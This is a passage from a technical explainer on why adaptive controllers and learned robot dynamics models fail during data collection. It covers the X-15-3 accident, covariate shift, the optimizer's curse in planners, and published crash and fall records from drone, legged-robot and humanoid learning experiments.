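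When the robot is almost upright, its movements are smaller than the sensor noise, and the estimates can drift along this line. Suppose they reach 0.71 and 0.3, and the software designs a new controller, $u_k = -2.37\,x_k$, to bring the lean to zero in one step. The true multiplier is then $1.2 - 2.37 = -1.17$, so the robot rocks back and forth, leaning further with each step.

The rocking provides the missing information. Data recorded under the new rule satisfy $a - 2.37\,b = -1.17$, and only the true pair fits both equations. The software corrects its estimates, the robot settles, the data become uninformative again, and the estimates start to wander again. In a simulation, each burst of rocking is brief and ends on its own. A real robot may hit its joint stops or fall before the estimates recover, even after an hour of smooth running.

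### Refitting and redesigning between runs

The ordinary data-collection cycle has a slower form of the same weakness, because a model that fits the data recorded under one controller may be wrong for the next. Anderson argues that, in general, an identified model is valid only for a restricted range of controllers, so the changes an adaptive algorithm proposes may make the system unstable.

The system of Rohrs and colleagues is a simple example. Under mild feedback its response is slow, the omitted lags hardly matter, and the single-lag model fits well. That model predicts that stronger feedback will improve the response. If a team doubles $\kappa$ after each round, from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and 16, the system stays stable. The next doubling takes $\kappa$ to 32, far past the stability limit of 17, and the model does not predict the resulting instability.

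By $\kappa = 8$, the true output rings after each change in the command, which a model with one lag cannot reproduce. An engineer who plots the prediction against the recording will see the misfit grow from round to round, which is a warning. Software that only adjusts the model's parameters may average the ringing away, much as a braking model without a delay compensated for it with a lower deceleration.

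So the next controller may be unsafe even if the fit converges from round to round. Smaller steps help because the ringing can appear before the loop becomes unstable, but only if someone checks for it and is prepared to add the missing dynamics to the model.

### Limits on adaptation

Control theorists responded to these failures by restricting when and how far a controller may adapt. A *dead zone* switches adaptation off while the error is small enough to be explained by noise and disturbances. In the drifting simulations, a dead zone wide enough to cover the disturbance's effect would have left the feedback setting unchanged. However, a dead zone leaves some error uncorrected, and the designer has to know in advance how large the disturbances can get.

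Bounds on the parameters work even if the drift continues. If the software never lets $\kappa$ exceed 8, drift cannot carry it to 17. For the balancing robot, a guaranteed lower bound of 0.5 on $b$ would have excluded the false estimate of 0.3. Here too, the protection depends on the number the designer supplies. The single-lag model would not provide a useful bound, because it predicts that every positive $\kappa$ is safe.

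Slower updates give the loop time to settle between changes and reduce the influence of any single noisy measurement. They do not prevent steady drift, and halving the adaptation speed only roughly doubles the time before the controller reaches the dangerous value. Cautious updating therefore also needs a stopping rule, such as freezing the estimates when the data contain no new information. The designer can also keep the data informative by adding a small varying test signal to the commands, although this disturbs the robot.

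*Adaptive Flight Control in the Presence of Limits on Magnitude and Rate* (Gaudio, Annaswamy and colleagues, 2019) presents an adaptive controller for aircraft whose control surfaces can move only so far and so fast. A limit on speed acts like an extra delay, because the surface is still moving to one position when the command changes. The paper proves that the motion stays bounded, assuming the designer knows bounds on the uncertain parameters and the order of the dynamics. In its simulations, related controllers that don't account for the limits become unstable.

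### The X-15-3 accident

An adaptive controller contributed to a fatal crash 15 years before Rohrs and colleagues published their analysis. The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968. Only one of the three built, the X-15-3, carried the MH-96, an adaptive control system made by Honeywell. On 15 November 1967, the X-15-3 broke up while descending from the edge of space, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes this as the only aerospace flight accident to that date in which a crew died on a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

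The MH-96 adapted only its gains, the factors by which it multiplied an error to obtain a movement of the control surfaces, and did not learn a dynamics model. A fixed reference model set the desired response, and the system corrected any difference between the desired and measured rates of rotation. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the system raised each gain until the controls began to oscillate at the verge of instability, then adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation below a preset level. NASA considered it an advantage that the designers did not need accurate prior knowledge of the aircraft's aerodynamics.

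The method suited an aircraft whose response to its controls changed greatly during a flight. In the near-vacuum at the top of the climb, the control surfaces had almost no effect and the gains rose to their maximum. As the aircraft descended into thicker air, the same surface movement produced a far larger force, as if $b$ were rising for the balancing robot. The gains then had to fall quickly enough to keep the loop stable, but they did not always do so. NASA reported that in some flight conditions, gains above the critical level combined with mechanical imperfections and electrical saturation to produce growing motions.

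*The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, gives the sequence of events. One minute after release, arcing in the motor of a wingtip experiment disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Warning lights came on for the flight-data computer and the instruments. During a planned wing-rocking manoeuvre, the aircraft began to drift slowly off its heading. Adams then reported that he had lost the automatic damping in pitch and roll, while ground control kept telling him the flight looked good. At 10:34:01 he reported a spin.

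The aircraft came out of the spin after three turns, in an inverted 45-degree dive. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 went into a *limit cycle*, an oscillation that feedback sustains. The MH-96 drove the control surfaces between the ends of their travel at their maximum speed of 26 degrees per second. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds after the oscillation began. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the structural loads from the oscillation destroyed the aircraft.

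By this account, the limit-cycle oscillation began only after the aircraft had left the spin, and it led to the loss of the aircraft in an emergency that Adams might otherwise have survived. He was supposed to switch off the MH-96 when he changed to manual control, but the evidence suggests he forgot. Barshi and colleagues think the oscillation would probably not have occurred if he had switched it off. They also note that engineers already knew the system tended to oscillate near maximum gain.

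They name several causes unrelated to adaptation. Managers had not required environmental tests of the experimental equipment. The main attitude display had two modes that a pilot could confuse, and Adams seems to have read one as the other. He had no reliable backup instruments at high altitude and was under an extreme workload. Ground controllers had clear signs of malfunction and could have aborted the mission, which would very likely have made the flight recoverable. A companion study, *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014), likewise traces the loss of control to combined electrical, flight-control and instrument failures that also affected the pilot's decisions.

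Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, tried to reproduce the accident in simulation. They had no flight recordings of the crash, so they worked from the radio transcript and published descriptions of the aircraft and the MH-96. They represented the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80 per cent loss of effect in the right control surface. The simulated aircraft then drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its flight path near peak altitude and went into a spinning dive, while the adaptive gains oscillated. In their explanation, the failure changed the dynamics so much that no gain available to the controller was adequate.

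The match supports that explanation but does not prove it. The 80 per cent figure is an assumption, and another fault might produce a similar path. The simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking or the recovery from the spin. It also replaced Adams with a simple feedback rule, so it did not model a pilot facing a confusing display. In a later article, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010) write more cautiously of how events "might have led" to the instability.

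They also simulated the aircraft with a modern adaptive controller that allowed for lost control effectiveness and the limits of the control surfaces. With this controller, the aircraft recovered from the same failure and completed the manoeuvre. The 2008 paper concludes that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have ended safely with such a controller, but one simulated failure is far too little evidence for that. The controller might have prevented the final oscillation, but it could not have stopped the arcing or corrected the misleading instruments.

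## Why does data collection take a robot where its model is worst?

The balancing robot's estimates of $a$ and $b$ drifted because smooth running produced no data that could separate them, and only the rocking did. Robots generally learn most from motions they have not tried yet, which are also the motions their models predict worst. Each new run also adds to the risk by changing the mix of states the robot visits, so accuracy on past runs is weak evidence of accuracy on the next. The risk grows further when software searches for the plan with the best predicted result, because it tends to pick one whose prediction is too optimistic.

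### Controlling and learning with the same command

Every command moves the robot and produces data. *Dual control* is the problem of choosing commands for both effects. *Output Feedback Minimax Adaptive Control* (2024) traces the idea to Feldbaum, who observed that the best controllers for uncertain systems tend to regulate and experiment at the same time. The two aims conflict because a command that keeps the robot steady usually produces little information about its dynamics. Rantzer's *Minimax optimal dual control* (2026) treats how strongly commands affect the system, $b$ in the balancing robot, as the central unknown, because a controller can learn it only by varying the input.

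Control engineers call data *persistently exciting* if they keep varying in every direction that matters for the estimate. For the balancing robot, let $\phi_k = (x_k, u_k)$ hold the lean and the command at step $k$. The data are persistently exciting if some window length $m$ and some $\alpha > 0$ satisfy

$$\sum_{i=k}^{k+m-1} \phi_i \phi_i^\top \succeq \alpha I \quad\text{for every } k,$$

which means that every window of $m$ steps contains at least a fixed amount of variation in each direction of the plane of leans and commands. The rule $u_k = -0.7\,x_k$ fails this test, because all its data lie on one line in that plane.

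A small random test signal $v_k$ fixes this. With $u_k = -0.7\,x_k + v_k$ and a random disturbance $w_k$, the lean follows

$$x_{k+1} = (a - 0.7\,b)\,x_k + b\,v_k + w_k ,$$

and the software can read $b$ from the response to $v_k$. If the disturbance has a standard deviation of 0.1° and the test signal one of $s$, the error in $b$ after $n$ steps is about $0.1/(s\sqrt n)$.

| Test signal $s$ | Typical lean | Typical error in $b$ after 100 steps |
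|---|---|---|
| none | 0.12° | no estimate possible |
| 0.05° | 0.13° | 0.20 |
| 0.5° | 0.59° | 0.02 |

The larger signal gives an estimate ten times better but makes the robot sway more than four times as far. The smaller signal reaches the same accuracy after 10,000 steps, with hardly any extra sway. So this robot can learn safely if it has enough time.

That works because the model is linear. The same two numbers apply at every lean angle, so the robot can learn them while standing almost upright. But most robots have some dynamics that appear only in certain states. For example, the air beneath a drone behaves differently close to the ground, and hovering at 10 m produces no data about this.

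### Exploring where the model is uncertain

If a model predicts some quantity with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and the sensor that measures it has noise of $\sigma_s$, then for bell-shaped errors one measurement yields

$$\tfrac12 \log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma_s^2}\right)$$

bits of information. With 1 cm of sensor noise, a measurement yields half a bit where the model is uncertain by 1 cm and 3.3 bits where it is uncertain by 10 cm. Software that tries to learn quickly will therefore plan runs through the states that the model predicts worst.

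*Learning Soft Robotic Dynamics with Active Exploration* tested such a strategy on soft robots. The software trains five neural networks on the same data and uses their disagreement to measure uncertainty. It then plans the motion with the largest total disagreement, runs it, and retrains the networks. On a simulated soft arm, the researchers compared this method with random commands and with a method that gathered data only while trying to reach one target. They tested all the models on 17,451 steps recorded across the arm's whole reach. Uncertainty-seeking exploration gave a mean squared error 4.6 times lower than random exploration and 14 times lower than the single-target method. Because these errors are squared, the typical error was about 2.1 and 3.7 times lower.

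Random exploration did badly because successive random torques largely cancelled, so the arm stayed close to its rest position. Five times as many runs nearly closed the gap for a nearby target, but not for one near the edge of the arm's reach. Bending that far takes a coordinated series of commands, which random choice almost never produces.

The informative motions also seem to have been forceful. When the researchers added a moderate penalty for effort, two of the three planners they compared switched to gentle motions and learned much less. The third planner assumes whichever dynamics within its error bounds would lead to the most informative states, and it kept exploring until the penalty reached its highest setting.

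None of these planners was constrained to a safe set. A soft arm can usually bend to its limits or touch an obstacle without damage, but the same objective could drive a rigid arm into a table. The soft arm's model predicted contact with a ball correctly only when its data included runs with the ball in reach. Without those runs, its predictions were wrong within a tenth of a second of simulated motion. A rigid robot would have to collide with objects to learn contact this way.

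### Why past accuracy is weak evidence

When a robot tries something new, the physics stays the same but the mix of states changes. Statisticians call this *covariate shift*. Let $p_{\text{old}}$ describe how often the recorded runs visited each state $x$, and $p_{\text{new}}$ how often the next run will visit it. Let $W$ be the largest value of the *density ratio* $p_{\text{new}}/p_{\text{old}}$. If the model's error in state $x$ is $\epsilon(x)$, then

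$$\mathbb E_{\text{new}}[\epsilon^2] = \int \epsilon(x)^2\,\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}\,p_{\text{old}}(x)\,dx \;\le\; W\,\mathbb E_{\text{old}}[\epsilon^2].$$

Suppose a drone's model predicts the vertical force with a typical error of 0.1 N over all its recorded flights. The drone spent 2 per cent of that time within 20 cm of the ground, and it will spend 20 per cent of its next flight there. The density ratio near the ground is 10, so the typical error could rise to $\sqrt{10} \times 0.1$, or about 0.32 N. This worst case occurs if all of the model's error is near the ground, where the model would be off by about 0.7 N. The typical error over the recorded flights is still only 0.1 N because the drone was rarely that low. Testing the model on held-back data from the same flights would not reveal the problem, because those data have the same mix of states.

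If the next run enters states that no earlier run visited, $W$ is infinite and the inequality gives no limit, so limiting the error requires another assumption. Liu and colleagues assume smoothness, so that the possible error grows in proportion to the distance from the nearest recorded state. If the true force and the learned force can each change by at most 2 N for every 1 m/s of speed, then flying 0.25 m/s faster than any recorded flight can add as much as 1 N of error.

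### Landing a drone faster and faster

Liu and colleagues built their method of safe exploration around this shift and tested it on a simulated drone that had to learn to land quickly. Near the ground, the rotors' downwash changes the lift, an effect called *ground effect* that is notoriously hard to model. They wrote the vertical motion as

$$m\ddot q + mg - c_T u^2 = d(q, \dot q),$$

where $q$ is the height, $u$ the command and $c_T$ the thrust coefficient. The unknown force $d$ is the ground effect. If the controller overestimates this force, it cuts the thrust too far and the drone drops.

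The drone started at a height of 1.5 m and counted as crashed if it hit the ground at 1 m/s or more. The software chose each landing from a family of paths

$$q_g(t) = 1.5\,e^{-Ct}(1 + Ct),$$

with other paths that levelled off above the ground. Doubling $C$ halves the landing time. All the planned landings end gently, because the planned speed falls to zero at the ground, so the risk comes from departing from the plan. A drone that is 10 cm too low reaches the ground while the plan still calls for a descent of about $0.08\,C$ m/s. At $C = 4$ per second that is 0.33 m/s, well within the limit. At $C = 12$ it is 0.98 m/s, which leaves almost no room for an error in speed.

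The software began with no data and only a rough assumption about the size of the unknown force. For each run, it chose the fastest landing whose tracking tube did not include a crash. The first landings were slow, but as data accumulated, the software chose larger values of $C$, and the drone stayed within the speed limit.

The density ratio explains why the speed has to rise gradually. For their learning method, Liu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

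$$\mathbb E_{\text{new}}[\epsilon^2] \le W\left[\frac{1}{2RB + \sigma_0^{-2}} + \lambda + 4M\hat{\mathfrak R} + 3M^2\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}\,\right].$$

The first term in the brackets is the spread that remains in the model's predictions after training, and $\lambda$ is the slack allowed when matching the model to the data. The third term is larger for more flexible models, which can fit chance patterns in the data. The last term shrinks as the number of data points $n$ grows. Because $W$ multiplies all of these terms, a thousand more slow landings would reduce some of them without making a fast landing much easier to certify. $W$ stays small for a slightly faster landing, and the data from that landing make it possible to certify an even faster one.

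Liu and colleagues compared their method with Gaussian processes, which predict the force in a new state from its similarity to recorded states. The user chooses a function in advance, called a kernel, that sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. The new method achieved better landing times than Gaussian processes with either of two common kernels. They attribute this to kernels that did not suit the ground effect, and report that tuning them was difficult. Better-tuned kernels might have narrowed the gap. The simulation may also have favoured the new method, which can use neural networks, because the simulated "true" ground effect was a neural network fitted to real flight data.

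The absence of crashes is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the drone landed with a safety margin too small to guarantee a safe landing. The proven bound is hard to evaluate, so the software used one predicted standard deviation, taken at the most uncertain point of the path, as the largest possible error. Even if the predicted distribution is correct and bell-shaped, the true force at that point falls outside this range about a third of the time.

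### The best-looking plan is often the most wrong

A planner that selects the shortest route past a pillar tends to choose one whose error hides a collision. Suppose a hundred plans all clear the pillar by 8 cm, and the model predicts each clearance with an independent, normally distributed error that has mean zero and a standard deviation of 4 cm. The largest of a hundred such errors is about 2.5 standard deviations, or 10 cm, so the plan with the best predicted clearance appears to clear the pillar by about 18 cm instead of 8 cm.

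A safety margin does not remove the effect. If the planner requires a predicted clearance of 15 cm, it has a 96 per cent chance of rejecting any one of these plans. With a hundred to choose from, there is still a 98 per cent chance that at least one appears to have enough clearance.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect in business decisions, where people rank options by estimated value and are then disappointed by the one they choose. In the paper's simplest example, reproduced in the online entry *Optimizer's curse*, the highest-rated of three equally good options is overestimated by 0.85 standard deviations. The overestimate grows with the number of options, and for the pillar it would be 3.4 cm with three plans and 13 cm with a thousand.

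Real plans violate these assumptions, mostly in ways that weaken the effect. Similar plans have similar errors, and an error shared by all the plans does not change their ranking. If half the error variance is shared, selection adds 7 cm instead of 10. Plans may also differ in true clearance. If those differences have a standard deviation of 12 cm, the plan that looks best usually is a good one, and the model overestimates its clearance by only about 3 cm.

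Uneven errors make the effect worse. Suppose ten of the hundred equally good plans pass through states with little data, where the standard deviation of the error is 12 cm. The planner then picks one of those ten about 90% of the time, and the average overestimate rises to about 19 cm. This can send a robot into states with little data even when the planner isn't programmed to explore.

*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) examined a simulated robot arm's failed attempts to grasp a cube and found that the learned model predicted the cube would attach to the arm even when the gripper missed. A better search could not have corrected this error. The researchers collected runs from the trained planner, including its failures, retrained the model on them, and then retrained the planner. On the harder goals, success rose from 66.6 to 84.8 per cent with one type of model and from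 83.4 to 88.6 per cent with another. The improvement came partly from failed grasps, which do no damage in simulation, but a drone would have to crash to gather the equivalent data.

*CriticJEPA* (2026) tested a planner's search on a frozen learned model of a simulated maze, starting from 720 saved states and executing the plans after 0, 10, 30 and 90 rounds of optimisation. The later rounds mainly improved the predicted score and did little for the actual result. Lowering the model's average error would not necessarily solve this. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that an accurate model can still rank two controllers in the wrong order.

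Other experiments found a smaller problem. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted and actual returns, meaning total rewards, for a simulated two-link pendulum that had to swing upright, and found only small differences across three training runs with ten test episodes each. The paper suggests this was because the planner looked only a short way ahead and replanned at every step, so errors had little time to affect the result. In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026), every planner overestimated its return, by about 2.1 units when planning 10 steps ahead and 2.5 when planning 30. But the researchers found no evidence that a partly gradient-based planner exploited the model more than random sampling did. They had also expected their method of estimating future rewards to cause some overestimation, so selection cannot account for all of it.

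The strength of the effect depends on how far ahead the planner looks, how many plans it considers and how unevenly the data cover them. Designers can limit it by restricting the search. *Back on Track* (2026) samples plans close to the actions that the robot's existing controller would take, because implausible actions push the model outside its training data. But a robot restricted to familiar actions collects mostly familiar data. *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) uses a cautious controller for deployment and a different rule for deciding which new data to collect, though the robot still has to make the exploratory runs.

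### How much learning does caution cost?

*Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* puts caution and curiosity into one rule. Let $\hat s$ be the estimated probability that a command sequence keeps the robot in the safe set, and $\sigma$ the uncertainty of that estimate. The software chooses the sequence with the largest $\sigma$ among those that satisfy

$$\hat s - \beta\sigma \ge 1 - \varepsilon,$$

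where $\varepsilon$ is the accepted risk and $\beta$ sets how cautiously the software treats its own uncertainty. A large $\sigma$ makes a sequence worth trying but also makes it harder to certify.

The researchers measured the trade-off on a simulated vehicle in a square area with turbulence in one part. The vehicle started with one known safe command sequence, and each run also had to bring it back near its starting point with at least the same probability. After 1,000 rounds, they used 1,000 command sequences to test how well the learned model predicted the probability that the vehicle would stay in the safe set.

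| Accepted risk | Mean squared error of the predicted probability |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.70 |
| 30% | 0.52 |
| 50% | 0.37 |
| no limit | 0.002 |

Removing the limit cut the error by a factor of about 300, but the comparison exaggerates how badly the cautious learner did. An error of 0.70 is very large for a probability, which ranges from 0 to 1. However, the method's estimate falls towards zero for command sequences unlike any it has tried, so most of the error probably comes from treating safe but untested sequences as unsafe. Such mistakes restrict what the robot can do but do not make it crash.

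More time may not close the gap. Learning slows wherever the safety probability is close to the threshold, because the software needs a very precise estimate before it can proceed. If a risky region separates two safe ones, exploration can stop permanently in the region where it started. Even the strictest setting allowed a 10 per cent chance of being outside the safe set at any moment, which few owners of a real drone would accept. A realistic limit would probably slow learning further, but a single two-dimensional simulation cannot show by how much.

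### When ordinary operation is enough

A robot does not always have to take risks to learn. Miao and colleagues' foam aeroplane learned to land from a human pilot's flights, without exploring on its own. According to the robotics textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), planning with a learned model works for fairly well-behaved systems when the data cover the relevant states and commands.

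Theory also sets limits on how much exploration a robot needs. Rantzer's optimal controller adds random test signals only while the data are insufficient, then treats the estimated model as exact. In *Structured exploration in the finite horizon linear quadratic dual control problem* (2019), exploration likewise occupies only part of a task. Where possible, the controller obtains its data by changing how it reacts to deviations, without any random signal. How well this works depends on the robot, including how close it is to instability. According to *Sequential learning and control* (2023), test signals chosen for the specific numbers that matter outperform the usual random exploration. All three papers deal with linear models, for which small motions can reveal the dynamics of large ones.

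Experiments on a real air-driven silicone arm showed both outcomes. For a target near the rest position, random motion produced as good a model as uncertainty-seeking exploration did. For a target near the edge of the arm's reach, uncertainty-seeking exploration was clearly better. Over 20 random targets, the model from uncertainty-seeking exploration had a largest tip error of 4.7 mm, compared with 49.4 mm for the model trained on a single target. The experiments repeated each method only three times, but the difference fits the simulation results.

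Ordinary operation therefore supplies enough data when the robot's future tasks resemble its past ones, but emergencies usually don't. If a cart has stopped a thousand times without braking harder than 1 m/s², its data fit a maximum deceleration of 4 m/s² as well as one of 2.5 m/s². If someone then steps in front of the cart and it has to brake fully, that stop will be the first to test its maximum deceleration.

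## What has gone wrong on real robots?

Most of the collisions in the experiments described so far happened in simulation. Hardware experiments are smaller, and researchers tend to report how well and how quickly a robot learned, not how often it fell or what broke. Accidents with humanoid robots outside research have drawn far more public attention, but press reports don't clearly indicate that anyone was collecting data at the time.

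### Vehicles that learn by crashing

In *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017) let a Parrot Bebop 2 quadrotor and a one-tenth-scale radio-controlled car collide while learning, but tried to keep the collisions slow. They assumed that the dynamics were roughly known and had the vehicles learn how likely a planned motion was to end in a collision, given the current camera image.

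A set of neural networks produced a score $f$ for each plan, and the disagreement between them gave its standard deviation $\sigma_f$. The planner then used a pessimistic collision probability,

$$\tilde P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\bar f + \lambda \sigma_f)}},$$

where $\bar f$ is the average score and $\lambda$ sets the degree of caution. An average score of −3 means a risk of 5 per cent if the networks agree. If they disagree with a standard deviation of 2, and $\lambda$ is 2, the planner treats the same plan as having a 73 per cent risk. It multiplies this risk by the square of the speed, so halving the speed cuts the penalty to a quarter. The vehicle therefore slows down where it is unsure.

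A human pilot first flew the quadrotor six times, and two of the flights ended in crashes. During training, a pilot took over whenever a crash was imminent, and the researchers counted each takeover as a collision. With the uncertainty term, the quadrotor had substantially fewer collisions, especially at high speed, but it took longer to approach its target speed.

The car was unprotected and could hit obstacles at full speed. Each experiment lasted about 15 minutes in rollouts of at most five seconds, so someone had to return the car to a starting point at least 180 times. The uncertainty term reduced crashes above 0.6 m/s by 13 per cent, a modest effect from only two repetitions. The trained car still collided in about 30 per cent of its rollouts, with or without the term.

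Lambert, Drew and colleagues (2019), in *Low Level Control of a Quadrotor with Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, started with no dynamics model of their robot, a 27 g Crazyflie quadrotor. In the faster of two versions, the robot first made short flights with random motor commands, which yielded 394 data points, or about eight seconds of flight. They trained a neural network on this data as a first dynamics model. The controller then compared 5,000 random commands at every step and picked the one that the model predicted would keep the quadrotor most level over the next quarter of a second.

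The Crazyflie quadrotor flew in rounds of ten flights, and the software retrained the model as the data accumulated. Flights typically failed when the quadrotor drifted into something or, early on, tilted more than 40 degrees. An emergency stop then cut the motors. After three minutes of data, it could hover for up to six seconds. Lambert and colleagues do not give a total for crashes, but twelve rounds produced 9,655 usable data points at 50 per second. That is an average of only 1.6 seconds per flight, so the robot must have come down abruptly many times.

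Some of these failures came mostly from missing measurements rather than the dynamics model. The controller received no measurement of horizontal position or speed, so it could hold the quadrotor level while it drifted into a wall. A Crazyflie with its standard controller also fails from drift after about the same time unless it gets position data from an external source.

The crashes also changed the robot's dynamics. After a collision, the motor commands needed for hovering shifted by more than 10 per cent, and replacing the damaged parts changed the dynamics again. Data recorded earlier therefore described a slightly different robot, which can add error to the model. The gyroscope became noisier over the robot's life, and Lambert and colleagues abandoned a series of tests at a higher control rate after repeated collisions left the quadrotor unable to take off cleanly. However, the early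 crashes produced data at extreme tilts that the model needed for later recoveries.

### Legged robots learning to walk outside simulation

The best-known walking experiments use *model-free* learning, which adjusts the controller directly from rewards without predicting the next state. The robots fall because the controller is untrained, not because a prediction was wrong, but the experiments are still useful evidence of what exploration does to hardware.

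In 2018 a Minitaur, a small four-legged robot with eight motors, learned to walk in about two hours and 400 attempts. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) and *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) both describe the work and warn that falls damage the robot. *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort* (Ha, Xu and colleagues, 2020) reports that people had to reset the robot by hand more than a hundred times.

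Ha and colleagues tried to eliminate those resets. Their 7 kg Minitaur learned two tasks in parallel, walking forwards and walking backwards, and the software always chose the direction that led back to the middle of the training area. A constraint penalised tilts of more than 15 degrees forwards or backwards, or more than 30 degrees sideways. When the robot fell, a hand-designed routine stood it up again. This took more than 12 seconds, which was longer than an attempt at walking.

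On flat ground, training took an hour and a half. Two of the three runs needed no human help, and in the third someone had to free the robot from a corner twice. Training took 5.5 hours on a soft mattress and 4.5 hours on a rubber doormat. These surfaces required 20 to 30 manual resets, largely because the training areas were smaller. These figures are not fall counts, since the robot usually got up by itself. Ha and colleagues report fall counts only from simulation, with about 40 falls with the constraint and over 100 without it.

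In *A Walk in the Park*, Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022) cut the training time to about 20 minutes on the Unitree A1, a more capable four-legged robot. They trained it four times on foam floor tiles, and once each on a mattress, deep bark mulch, a lawn and a hiking trail. The robot wore a protective shell. An attempt ended when its body tilted by more than 30 degrees, and a separate learned controller then put it back on its feet. After ten minutes on the foam, the robot was taking large steps but could not keep its balance. By 15 minutes it had settled on more cautious steps. They report that it fell much less on the mattress, but they publish no counts of falls or damage.

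Smith and colleagues describe one failure that came from a wrong objective, which better dynamics could not have fixed. In early tests, the reward measured forward speed relative to the robot's own body, so falling onto its head counted as moving forward quickly. The robot learned to dive forwards, and changing the reward to speed along the ground fixed this. They also changed the default leg posture early on, which reduced the number of failures during exploration.

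### Humanoids and robot arms since 2025

Few teams train humanoids on hardware because humanoids lose their balance so easily. According to *Robot Trains Robot* (2025), researchers usually hang the robot from a fixed gantry, which restricts its movements and tends to drag it about. Hu, Shi and colleagues replaced the gantry with a robot arm attached to the humanoid's shoulders by four elastic ropes. A sensor measures how hard the ropes pull. The arm follows the humanoid as it walks on a treadmill and gradually lowers itself so that the ropes carry less weight. If the humanoid leans too far or pulls too hard, the system halts and the arm lifts the humanoid back into position.

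With this support, a humanoid called ToddlerBot roughly doubled its walking speed in 20 minutes of training. It also learned to swing on the ropes from scratch in 15 minutes. ToddlerBot is 56 cm tall and weighs 3.4 kg, and Hu and colleagues chose it partly because it could train unattended without damaging itself. They argue that the method would work for full-size humanoids, since some industrial arms can lift 600 kg. However, a heavier robot's falls would do much more damage. If the centre of mass is at half the robot's height, a fall releases about 9 J in ToddlerBot and about 400 J in a humanoid that is 1.8 m tall and weighs 47 kg.

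In the clearest case of damage, Gao and colleagues report that two G1 humanoids were broken "to some extent". The motors also overheated, so the breakages may have had more than one cause.

*SHOES* (2026) reports no emergency interventions or hardware damage while a legged robot trained to adapt its walk to footwear. Its controller trained on the robot for 30,000 steps at 50 steps per second, or about ten minutes of motion, while a component called SafeBox constrained the exploration. The robot had learned to walk before this training began, which probably helped a good deal.

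An arm bolted to a table cannot fall over, but it can hit obstacles or jam whatever it is holding. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists the situations in which a human supervisor normally has to step in: the arm hovers around one spot, moves steadily away from the target because its estimates of the value of its actions are wrong, heads for an obstacle, or gets stuck against the target.

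Their software handles these cases with one recorded human demonstration. If the gripper strays more than 2 cm from the relevant part of the demonstrated path, the software can guide it back. If the arm stays stuck for 20 steps near the target, it retreats to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration. Two arms learned six tasks this way. After eight minutes of training, the arm inserted a USB plug in all 50 test attempts. An earlier method without these interventions succeeded in 20 out of 50 after the same training time. The methods also differed in other ways, including that the earlier one started from 20 demonstrations, but the result suggests that correcting an arm when it strays or gets stuck can also speed up its learning.

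### Why the failure rates cannot be compared

These experiments measured different things, and the most useful figure is often missing.

| Robot | Experience on hardware | Published figure | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bebop 2 quadrotor | five rounds of flights, repeated five times | collisions, including pilot takeovers | how many were actual impacts |
| Crazyflie quadrotor | three minutes of usable data | flight time | total number of crashes |
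| Minitaur, flat ground | 1.5 hours per run | 0, 0 and 2 manual resets | falls from which it got up by itself |
| Unitree A1 | 20 minutes per run | walking speed | falls and damage |
| Legged robot with footwear | about 10 minutes | no emergency interventions or damage | falls that did no harm |

The Minitaur had far fewer resets per hour than the radio-controlled car, but this doesn't show that it was safer, because someone reset the car after every rollout, whether or not it had crashed. An automatic recovery routine also reduces resets without preventing falls. Foam floors and protective shells make otherwise damaging falls harmless, and a 27 g quadrotor can survive many crashes that would destroy a heavier machine. Published results may also leave out early tests, when failures are probably most common.

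The absence of damage in such short runs is weak evidence that damage is rare. If damaging failures occur independently at a constant rate of $r$ per minute, the chance of seeing none in ten minutes is $e^{-10r}$. This is about 5 per cent at $r = 0.3$, so ten minutes without damage cannot rule out a rate of about 18 failures per hour at 95 per cent confidence.

The counts also mix several causes. Of the five robots in the table, only the Crazyflie used a dynamics model that it was learning from scratch, and some of its crashes came from missing position measurements. These experiments therefore show that learning on hardware often involves falls and collisions, but not what share of these a better dynamics model would have prevented.

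### Does training in simulation remove the danger?

A robot training in a simulator can fall repeatedly without breaking anything. But the simulator is itself a dynamics model, and the *sim-to-real gap*, the difference between simulated and real behaviour, comes largely from errors in that model. The controller learns whatever works in the simulator, even if it works only there. Its first run on the real robot is the first test of the simulator's predictions about that controller.

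The most common remedy is *parameter randomisation*, usually called domain randomisation. The designer trains one controller in many versions of the simulator, each with different physical properties. If $\mu$ stands for those properties and $J(\pi, \mu)$ for the total reward that controller $\pi$ earns with them, training looks for

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi\; \mathbb E_{\mu \sim p}\,[\,J(\pi, \mu)\,],$$

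where the designer chooses the distribution $p$. *Learning to Get Up Across Morphologies* (2025), which trains humanoids to stand up after a fall, varies the mass and centre of mass by 10 per cent in either direction. The hope is that the real robot falls somewhere within the range.

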